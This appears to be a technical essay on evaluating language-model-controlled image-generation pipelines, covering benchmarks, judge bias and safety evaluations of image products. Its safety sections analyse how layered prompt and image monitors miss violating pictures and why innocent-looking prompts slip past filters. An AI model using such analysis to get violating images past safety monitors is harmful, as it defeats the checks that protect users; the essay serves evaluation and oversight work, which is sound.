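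Accuracy on facts shown in the new pictures followed the same pattern. With the controller unchanged, it was 23.23 with the standard generator, 39.13 with the trained one and 59.64 with GPT-Image-2. The controller had already found much of what the pictures needed, but the standard generator could not reliably draw it. A different prompt might have fixed some of those pictures, but for dense charts and tables full of small text, a better generator is likely to help more than rewriting the prompt again.

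## How to measure the pipeline separately from the language model

*GenDAG* reports WISE scores of 88.70 for Qwen-Image-2.1 with GenDAG and 88.10 for Nano Banana Pro with no agent. The scores are almost equal, but the GenDAG system used an open generator, dozens of language-model calls, stored search results and several pictures per request, while Nano Banana Pro drew one picture from the user's own prompt.

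A pipeline's score depends on at least five things, which we can write as

score = S(controller, generator, tool list, budget, judge).

If two systems differ in several of these, the difference between their scores is a combined effect. A matched comparison changes one and holds the others fixed. WeAgent-MMGenEdit's training results are informative because the controller stayed the same while the image editor improved.

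A pipeline that makes pictures needs three kinds of test, one that changes only the language model, one that changes only the tools, and one that changes only the image generator. Two recent projects on tool use are examples of the first two. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares language models on 191 long tasks. It runs every model in the same version of the same software and replaces that software's own tools with 27 standard ones, so differences in the results should come from the language models. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and changes the toolbox, so differences should come from the tools.

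### A matched test for each level of control

Huang and colleagues propose a protocol that sorts systems by the latest decision the controller can change. Each level has its own comparison:

| Level | What the controller can decide | What stays fixed | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Prompt, seeds, settings, number of pictures | This is the baseline |
| L1 | The generator's input | Generator, seeds, settings, number of pictures | The original prompt or a fixed rewriting rule |
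| L2 | Which model or tool to run | Available models and tools, cost | A fixed, random, frequency-based or best-possible choice |
| L3 | What to do after seeing a result | First plan, tools, generator, judge, total budget | An open loop with the same budget |
| L4 | How to handle later tasks | Kind of later task, tools, generator, budget | Memory removed, shuffled, out of date or irrelevant |

A system's level depends only on what its controller can do, not on how many models it contains or how good its pictures are. When the level is in doubt, Huang and colleagues assign the lower one.

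The L0 baseline should score firm requirements, such as the right number of objects or the exact wording of a sign, separately from general quality. Otherwise high marks for beauty can make up for a missing object. Under WISE's original weights, a realistic and attractive picture of entirely the wrong thing could get 30% of the marks.

At L1, the tester sends the user's prompt and the controller's prompt to the same generator with the same seeds. If a service does not accept seeds, the tester can average over many pictures for each prompt. Huang and colleagues also recommend trying the rewritten prompts on other generators, since a prompt that suits one may not suit another.

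At L2, every policy must have the same tools. Visual ChatGPT gained many abilities simply by having 22 image models, so a fair test of its controller would give a fixed rule the same 22. A perfect router, which always makes the best possible choice, sets the upper limit, and the amount by which another router falls short is called routing regret. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the best single generator succeeded on 90 and a perfect router on 94. A router that succeeded on 91 would have a regret of three prompts and would achieve a quarter of the possible gain over the best generator.

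That upper limit is easy to set too high. Suppose two generators each succeed half the time on every prompt, independently of each other. If the tester looks at both pictures and counts the better one, the "perfect" router scores 75%, but no router that chooses before seeing the pictures could do better than 50% on average. The tester should use one batch of pictures to pick the better generator and another to measure its success.

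L3 needs an open-loop version that can use as many resources as the closed loop but cannot see the pictures until the end. The final score doesn't show how the loop works, so Huang and colleagues also want to know how often the controller's diagnoses are right, how often a right diagnosis leads to a successful repair, and what the repairs damage. Suppose a controller reports one fault in each of 50 pictures, 40 of the faults are real, and it repairs 24 of them. Then 80% of its diagnoses are right, and 60% of those lead to a successful repair. If it also spoils 4 of the 10 pictures that had nothing wrong, the final score shows only the net gain of 20 pictures.

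A tester can also intervene directly. If the controller reports that the otter's scarf is missing, the tester can compare the repair it proposes with an unrelated edit. If both restore the scarf equally often, the diagnosis didn't cause the improvement. The tester can also plant a known fault, such as an irrelevant reference image or a false criticism, and check whether the controller recovers within the same budget.

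For L4, the system first gains experience on one set of tasks and is then tested on new ones, because a stored record of the same task would supply the answer. Shuffled memory is a useful control because it adds as much text to the controller's input as real memory but little relevant information. If ComfyClaw did equally well with skills from unrelated requests, the content of its skills would not explain the gain.

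Removing a part of the system usually also changes its cost. A pipeline without feedback is often cheaper, and one without memory may search more. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend one comparison with equal numbers of calls and another with equal cost. Suppose a generator charges 4 cents per picture, and an agent makes three pictures and spends 16 cents on language-model calls, for a total of 28 cents. The generator alone gets three attempts if the number of pictures is equal and seven if the cost is equal.

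The experiments described so far meet only parts of this proposed protocol. OctoT2I included a random router for comparison, and GEMS included a best-of-five baseline, but SCOPE's version without repair may have made fewer pictures than the full system. This shortfall matters most for L3 systems, where extra attempts are most easily mistaken for skilled repair. Huang and colleagues found that these systems account for most of the growth in the field since 2025.

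### Dividing the credit between agent and generator

To compare levels with each other, Huang and colleagues suggest adding one kind of decision at a time and measuring the gain at each step. But the size of each gain can depend on the order of the steps. GenDAG's WISE scores are an extreme case:

| | Generator alone | With GenDAG | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 45.90 | 88.70 | 42.80 |
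| GPT-Image-2 | 82.60 | 89.30 | 6.70 |
| Gain from the better generator | 36.70 | 0.60 | |

Adding the agent and switching to the better generator together raise the score by 43.40 points over Qwen-Image-2.1 alone. How much each change contributes depends on which is made first, and both ways of splitting the gain are correct. If the agent is added first, it contributes 42.80 points and the better generator 0.60. If the generator is switched first, it contributes 36.70 points and the agent 6.70.

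The two gains overlap heavily. If they were independent, the full system would score 45.90 + 42.80 + 36.70 = 125.40, above the maximum of 100. It actually scores 89.30, which is 36.10 points lower, partly because a score near 90 leaves little room for improvement and partly because both changes fix the same failures. *GenDAG* suggests that GPT-Image-2 recognized the missing snowman through built-in reasoning, so the "generator alone" may already do some of a controller's work.

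One way to divide the credit is to average over the possible orders. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. In general, if v is the score of a set of parts, part i receives

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(earlier parts and i) − v(earlier parts).

With two parts there are two orders, so

φ(agent) = (42.80 + 6.70) / 2 = 24.75,

φ(generator) = (36.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 18.65.

The two values add up to the full 43.40, and neither part gains from being listed first, so the average is a fair summary of the four scores. The agent's value of 24.75 does not mean that the agent made 57% of each picture or would add 24.75 points to any particular system.

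For a practical decision, the individual gains are more useful than the average. A developer who already pays for GPT-Image-2 can expect to gain about 6.70 points by adding the agent. One who already runs GenDAG with Qwen-Image-2.1 would gain 0.60 points by switching to GPT-Image-2. That is six requests out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An average can even hide a drop in score. On AgentGen-Bench, the same calculation gives a gain of 9.91 points from the agent, although the agent lowered GPT-Image-2's score by 4.78 points. The agent's large gain with Qwen-Image-2.1 outweighs that loss.

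The result also depends on the baseline and the benchmark. If the baseline is Qwen-Image-2.1 with its official prompt rewriter, the agent's credit on WISE falls to 12.05 points and the generator's to 5.95. On GenEval 2, with Qwen-Image-2.1 alone as the baseline, the generator gets slightly more credit than the agent, 35.3 points against 33.8.

The calculation also doesn't divide the agent's contribution among its parts. GenDAG adds a language model, search, code and extra pictures all at once, so its 24.75 points include any gain that would have come from generating three pictures without planning. To separate four parts, each present or absent, a tester needs scores for 2⁴ = 16 combinations and an average over the 24 orders in which the parts can be added. Some combinations make no sense, such as a search tool with no controller to use it.

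The table also has no row for the language model without an image generator, so it shows what the agent adds to a generator but not what the generator adds to the language model. GenDAG's controller, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, could try to draw the WISE subjects in SVG, and a score for those drawings would supply the missing row.

### Testing plans and tool calls

Another approach is to test the controller's decisions directly, without judging any pictures. HuggingGPT's developers did this by comparing types of task with an answer key. Three later benchmarks made such tests more thorough:

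| Benchmark | Requests | Tools | Do the tools run? | Early GPT-4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskBench (2023) | 17,331 | 103, in three sets | No | 81.54 for tools, 54.70 for connections |
| m&m's (2024) | 882 | 33 | Yes | 88.46 for tools, 97.73% of plans ran |
| GTA (2024) | 229 | 14 | Yes | 46.59% for final answers |

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) built *TaskBench* by starting from the answers. They drew a graph of tools, connecting two tools when one's output could serve as the other's input or when one could follow the other. They then picked a small part of the graph and had GPT-4 write a request that would need exactly those tools and fill in the arguments. Software and people checked the results.

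TaskBench scores tools and connections separately, using F1, which combines precision P (the share of the controller's choices that are right) with recall R (the share of the right choices that it made):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

HuggingGPT's plan for the picture of the reading girl had six tasks, but the request needed only four. All four were in the plan, so precision is 4/6, recall is 1 and the F1 for tools is 0.80. Three of the plan's five connections were necessary and no necessary connection was missing, so the F1 for connections is 0.75.

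The GPT-4 scores in the table are for TaskBench's Hugging Face tools. On the same set, GPT-3.5 scored 69.49 for tools and 33.36 for connections, so choosing the right models is evidently easier than passing the right output to each. GPT-4 wrote the requests and arguments, so its own score may be too high. TaskBench's tools exist only as descriptions, with made-up file names such as `example.jpg`, so nobody could run the plans.

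*m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticized this and supplied working tools and real inputs. A fixed program wrote the correct plans, apart from some prompts that GPT-4 reworded, and three people had to approve each plan. The benchmark distinguishes a wrong plan from a good plan that fails because of a tool.

The share of plans that run is a poor measure of quality because it can rise without the model choosing better tools. When software checked Llama-2-70B's plans and returned specific errors, the share that ran rose from 31.52% to 71.32%, but the F1 score for tool choice fell slightly, from 54.40 to 54.05.

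Prompts are harder to score. GPT-4's F1 was about 90 for the names of arguments but only 51 when their values also had to match the answer key. Many of the mismatches may be harmless. For example, "a shark on a book cover" and "a book cover with a shark" are equally good prompts. Comparing text cannot show which prompt gives the better picture, so a test of the plan cannot judge the choice of prompt, which matters most when calling an image generator.

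*GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses requests that people wrote without naming the tools or the steps. In a typical request, the user asks for a table to be turned into a chart in the style of an example image. The controller has to select the steps itself, which are reading the image, extracting the table's text and then plotting it.

GTA tests each controller in two ways. In the step-by-step mode, the controller receives the correct first n steps and predicts the next. In the end-to-end mode, it runs the tools itself, so its earlier mistakes can affect later steps. GPT-4o picked the right tool more often than GPT-4 (70.38% against 61.40%) but got fewer final answers right (41.52% against 46.59%). The arguments GPT-4o passed to the tools were slightly less accurate, and across the 16 models, argument accuracy was the best predictor of the final result.

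GTA includes 57 requests for pictures, but it scores the arguments the controller sends to the tools rather than the pictures they produce. Wang and colleagues reason that the arguments determine the outcome. This is nearly true of a drawing program, but an image generator's output also depends on the seed, and the picture may leave out half of what the prompt describes. They also discarded requests on which a tool had failed. That is sensible in a test of the controller, but it means GTA measures how well the controller would do with tools that work.

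Researchers still use GTA. *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (2024) raised a controller's accuracy from 43.59% to 52.56% by increasing its training examples from 6,000 to 20,000. *ReGRPO* (2026) compares controllers that each get one attempt, with no other model checking their work, so extra attempts can't be mistaken for better planning.

The benchmark's successor, *GTA-2*, appeared in April 2026. It keeps the original requests and adds long, open-ended workflows. Leading models scored below 50% on the original requests, and the best completed only 14.39% of the workflows. The software that ran the model also substantially affected the results, so a test of the language model partly measures that software.

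Other new tests have many more tools. *TOBench* (2026) offers 324, including speech and video tools, but it kept only 100 tasks because some tools were too unreliable. Like GTA, it will therefore make pipelines look more reliable than they are. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) studies which tool descriptions the controller should see. It lets each competing method show the controller the same number of tools, and it includes some requests that need no tool. Such requests are useful for testing image agents too, since unnecessary searches can make a picture worse.

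### Errors that inflate the results

The most obvious error is comparing an agent's best picture with a generator's only picture. If the same judge picks the best picture and scores it, extra pictures can raise the score even when none of them is better.

Suppose a generator makes eight equally good pictures, and the judge's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the eight scores will be about 1.42 × 5 ≈ 7 points too high on average. A second, independent judge would find no improvement. The baseline should therefore get the same number of attempts, and a judge that took no part in choosing should score the winner.

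Feedback loops make the problem worse, because the controller changes its prompts until the judge accepts the picture. The picture may pass only because of the judge's mistakes, as when the judge always marks a blurred sign as correct. Huang and colleagues recommend three separate judges, one to criticize pictures, one to decide when to stop, and one to score the result. People should examine cases where the internal score rises but a firm requirement fails.

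GenDAG follows the most important part of this advice because MiMo-V2.6-Flash checks its pictures during a run and other models score them for the benchmarks. GenRouter, one of its rivals, received feedback from the benchmark scores, which the others did not.

Separate judges can still share errors. On WISE and GenEval 2, GenDAG uses Qwen models as judges, and its open generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, is also a Qwen model. If models from one family tend to misread the same details, the judges may score Qwen-Image-2.1 too high relative to GPT-Image-2. This bias would matter less when measuring how much the agent improves Qwen-Image-2.1, because the generator is the same with and without the agent.

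Tools can also change between tests. A web search returns new pages, and a company may update a generator without changing its name, or switch some users to a new one before others, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's image feature. GenDAG avoids the search problem by using a fixed library of 124,648 text documents and 54,314 images. GTA instead uses questions whose answers should not change, such as a university's ranking in a particular year.

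*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) requires every published result to have a record that identifies the tasks, the component that chose the actions, and the information needed to freeze or replay the run. Testers may be unable to freeze a hosted generator, but they can at least run both sides of a comparison during the same period and keep all the pictures.

An evaluation also needs a clear rule for handling failed requests. In GenDAG's tests, the Qwen-Image-2.1 systems could restart a failed run, for up to six attempts in total, and a final failure scored zero. GPT-Image-2 declined 17 requests for safety reasons, and Nano Banana Pro returned no picture 135 times. A zero is reasonable from the point of view of a user who needed the picture, but it is weak evidence that the generator couldn't have drawn it.

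### A reporting list

A report on a language model and its tools should give three results separately, on the same requests and with the same judge:

1. Native capability is the score when the language model cannot call another generative model. The report should specify the permitted formats, such as SVG or image tokens, and the limits on output and attempts.
2. Capability with named tools is the score of one fixed pipeline in ordinary use. The report should name every model and tool and include the generator's score on the original prompts.
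3. Best capability found under a stated budget is the highest score that the testers reached by trying different prompts, tools and procedures. They should choose the winning method on one set of requests and score it on another. Since a longer search might find something better, this result is a lower bound on what the system can do.

Zhou and colleagues report a native result for GPT-6 Astra, based on its code, and a separate result for the generator GPT-image-2. Neither result measures Astra calling GPT-image-2.

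Each of the three results needs the same supporting information:

- the version of each model, the dates of the tests, and any weights that changed
- the tool list, the descriptions that the controller saw, and whether searches used the live web
- the number of pictures, language-model calls and tokens per request, with the cost and time, including failed attempts
- the seeds, or the number of repeated requests if the service accepts no seeds
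- the method for choosing the final picture, and the judges used inside and outside the pipeline
- separate counts of refusals, technical failures and wrong pictures
- pass rates for firm requirements, with margins of error
- the number of requests on which the pipeline did worse than the generator alone

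## How safety evaluations treat the combined system

In safety tests, as in tests of picture quality, the controller and the image generator affect each other's results, so a result for one may not hold for the whole pipeline.

### Why a result for one model is not enough

A user might ask for a news photograph of a politician taking a bribe at a dinner that never happened. A language model that outputs only text can write a one-line prompt for the picture. A realistic photograph made from that prompt might fool many people, even though the prompt itself would fool nobody. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company's published account of its safety tests, covers jailbreaks, health advice and hallucinations, among other subjects. Good results on those tests are weak evidence that the pictures an image generator would make from either model's prompts are safe.

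Testing the generator alone can also mislead. It may understate the pipeline's risk because the generator lacks the facts that would make a harmful picture useful. In the WeAgent-MMGenEdit tests, a controller with search and code tools usually made GPT-Image-2's pictures more accurate, and it could do the same for a harmful diagram. The test may also overstate the pipeline's risk, because a controller can refuse a request or tone it down.

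Testers cannot always evaluate a commercial generator on its own. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 evaluation of models from several companies, gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on a benchmark of risky prompts, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro made some pictures safer by altering the prompts, so its 52% measures the generator combined with some form of prompt rewriting.

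Safety evaluations can have three different targets:

- A model evaluation gives inputs to one model and examines its outputs.
- An evaluation with named tools examines what a fixed pipeline can do, often with the safety filters off.
- A product evaluation includes the filters, and measures what users actually receive.

A pipeline may be able to make many harmful pictures even when the product's filters stop nearly all of them. Test results for the filtered product are then reassuring for its users, but they do not apply to an open generator that someone downloads and runs without filters.

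### ChatGPT Images 2.0 with and without thinking

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is unusually informative because it reports results for separate parts of the system. Classifiers first screen the user's request. A monitor, which is a reasoning model that can read images, then checks everything sent to the image generation tool and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

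OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that violate its policies on subjects such as violence and sexual content. A grading model judged each resulting picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then worked out which of the violating pictures each layer of safeguards would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
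| Share of those caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures that neither layer caught | 27 | 58 |
| The same, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode has more pictures because its first run produced too few violations to measure detection well, so OpenAI ran the prompts again.

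The share of violating pictures was less than a third as high in thinking mode as without it. OpenAI attributes this to training that teaches the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. If thinking mode is a language model that calls the same image model, as seems likely, most of the difference comes from the language model.

The safeguards, however, missed 12.5% of the violating pictures in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. This gap could appear even if they worked equally well on the same material in both modes. If the thinking model makes the most blatant requests safe, the remaining violations probably come from prompts that look more innocent, and these are harder to catch. The published totals are consistent with this explanation but are not enough to confirm it.

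The two differences almost exactly cancel out. The share of unsafe pictures that would reach the user is the share that break the policy multiplied by the share that the safeguards miss:

standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%,

thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%.

So thinking mode looks much safer without the filters, the filters look much more effective in standard mode, and the two finished products are practically equal. Quoting only one of these results could mislead readers about the other two.

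OpenAI also tested whether Images 2.0 could make pictures, such as infographics, that would help a novice produce dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough to be of some help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high capability in biology. It tested the monitor on 772 pictures in this risk category and reports that it was about as accurate as the monitor for text, but does not give the rates.

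OpenAI reasoned that image models pose no meaningful risk of cyberattacks or AI self-improvement because they cannot write and run code. This argument is sound for the image model, but it doesn't cover a language model that can use both a code tool and an image generator. That system's risks in these areas have to be assessed by testing the language model with its tools.

### Images 2.5 and 2.6

The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports only what happened at the end of each request. OpenAI tested both versions of the new image model, Sunburst and Flare, and tested Images 2.0 again for comparison:

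| | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Images 2.0 also did worse here than in April, when the unsafe share was 0.87% in standard mode. The test prompts or the safeguards may have changed in between, so comparing figures from different cards is unreliable. Rerunning the old model, as OpenAI did, avoids most of this problem.

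The "blocked" column doesn't separate requests that a filter stopped in advance from pictures that the monitor stopped afterwards. For sexual content, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts sent to Sunburst, but we can't tell how many of those prompts Sunburst would have drawn pictures for. The April results are better for judging this because they count the violating pictures before any blocking.

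Some categories also have few prompts. Sunburst and Flare showed no unsafe pictures in response to prompts about extremism, but the published percentages suggest there were only 39 such prompts. With so few, a true failure rate of 7% could still produce no failures. The highest failure rates were 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, in a category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

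The new card also replaces part of the April argument about code with the test in which the image models answered questions inside a picture. The questions came from OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity tests for language models. Neither model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in either field, though OpenAI kept the biology safeguards as a precaution. The test measures what an image model can work out by itself, but in a pipeline the controller can work out the answer, so the image model only has to draw it.

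OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, up from 3 billion reported for Images 2.5, and that the new version can make GIFs. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for 2.6 that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. Images 2.6 needs its own tests because an animation can depict an act that no single frame shows, so results for still pictures from 2.5 may not carry over.

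### What the April and September cards leave out

Neither the April nor the September card isolates the effect of web search, and the September card has no results for thinking mode. The April card mentions that thinking mode can use live search results, but the new danger it describes is greater realism, which could make deepfakes more convincing. Search could add a different risk by supplying accurate facts or photographs of a real person. Evaluators could measure this by sending the same requests through thinking mode with search on and off, and counting the violating pictures before any filter acts.

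The cards also don't report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. A filter that blocked everything would score 100% on the April measure of safe output. The cards don't give separate results for edits to uploaded pictures either, although the September card describes a new check that examines the picture and the prompt together.

OpenAI cautions that its test prompts do not represent ordinary use, so the published rates do not measure how many unsafe pictures people receive. At 4 billion images a week, even one failure in a million would mean 4,000 unsafe pictures a week.

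Both cards describe ways to identify a picture as AI-generated. OpenAI attaches metadata about the picture's origin and adds an invisible watermark, for which it has used Google DeepMind's SynthID since Images 2.5. OpenAI publishes no detection rates for either method. Such rates would be useful for longer pipelines, where a later step might crop the picture, draw text over it or save it as a new file.

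### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. The Act's preamble, in *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for general-purpose AI models to be "set apart" from AI systems to give legal certainty. *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes a definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of application. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions.

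By these definitions, GPT-6 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a system. HuggingGPT would be a system that contains many models. Its controller is a general-purpose model, but its pose detector probably isn't, because it does only one job. Image generators are harder to classify because they produce one kind of output on almost any subject. BFL has signed a code of practice for providers of general-purpose models, which suggests that it expects at least one of its generators to be classified as one.

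AI agents have no legal definition of their own. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has an interface, which is a system component. Connecting a controller to an image generator and offering the result to users would therefore normally create an AI system.

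A company cannot avoid the EU AI Act's rules for models by selling only the finished system. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider sells it as part of its own product. A narrow exception covers some internal uses, but it never applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models.

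The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, and models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Systems have other obligations, including transparency rules for certain AI systems. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines on those rules from July 2026.

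### What the Code of Practice asks about tools

BFL signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help providers comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary and confirms that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have also signed it.

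The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter concerns models and not systems, but it also recognizes that a model's effects depend on its surroundings. Providers should therefore consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the design of the surrounding system, any programs that may use the model, and how much computing power it will have when it runs. An image generator that the provider itself offers as a tool is clearly part of a system the provider can foresee.

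The Code also commits providers to lighter evaluations at points they choose in a model's life, which they must describe and justify in their safety frameworks. They can define these points by time, training compute, user access or "affordances", meaning roughly what the model's surroundings allow it to do. A provider could therefore decide to test a language model again when an image generator is added.

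A full assessment includes model evaluations, risk scenarios, risk estimates and monitoring after release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based on the Code. The framework requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying hard enough to bring out a model's abilities that the test does not underestimate them. Testing a controller without an image generator would probably fall short of that standard if people ordinarily use the two together.

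In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs say they drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The chapter therefore probably doesn't cover most developers of the specialist models that Claude can reach through Hugging Face.

### Who should test an assembled pipeline?

Language model developers have good reason not to promise safety with every tool. A controller with 20 optional tools has more than a million possible combinations of tools, and others can connect it to a generator that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. The developer may also be unable to see a tool's code or know when it changes. The Code reflects these difficulties by covering only reasonably foreseeable software.

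Many combinations are foreseeable, however, such as GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own image models, or Claude with FLUX 3 Image through BFL's server. A company that promotes such a combination has a poor excuse if it says it could not have foreseen it.

It seems natural to make the people who assemble a pipeline responsible for testing it, because they know things that the model developers do not, such as the exact tool list, the instructions to the controller and the likely users. But few of them could repeat OpenAI's April evaluation, which involved about 10,000 pictures, ten judgments of each, and access to every layer of safeguards. A small company that uses a hosted generator may see only a picture or a refusal, without learning which safeguard acted. With an open generator, it can examine every step but has to supply the filters itself.

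Testing the parts separately does not fill this gap, since research has found that people can misuse combinations of individually safe models. Samwald and colleagues recognize the importance of cooperating with the businesses that build on a model, including through agreements to share information about risks. They say this in the chapter's introductory recitals, in much less specific terms than the commitments that follow.

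In a workable division of testing, model developers would test the tools they offer or promote and publish results with and without filters, as OpenAI did in April. The company that assembles a pipeline would test only what it adds. For example, a shop that connects Claude to an image generator for product photographs could leave the biology tests to the developers and check whether its own instructions and reference photos lead to misleading pictures of its products.
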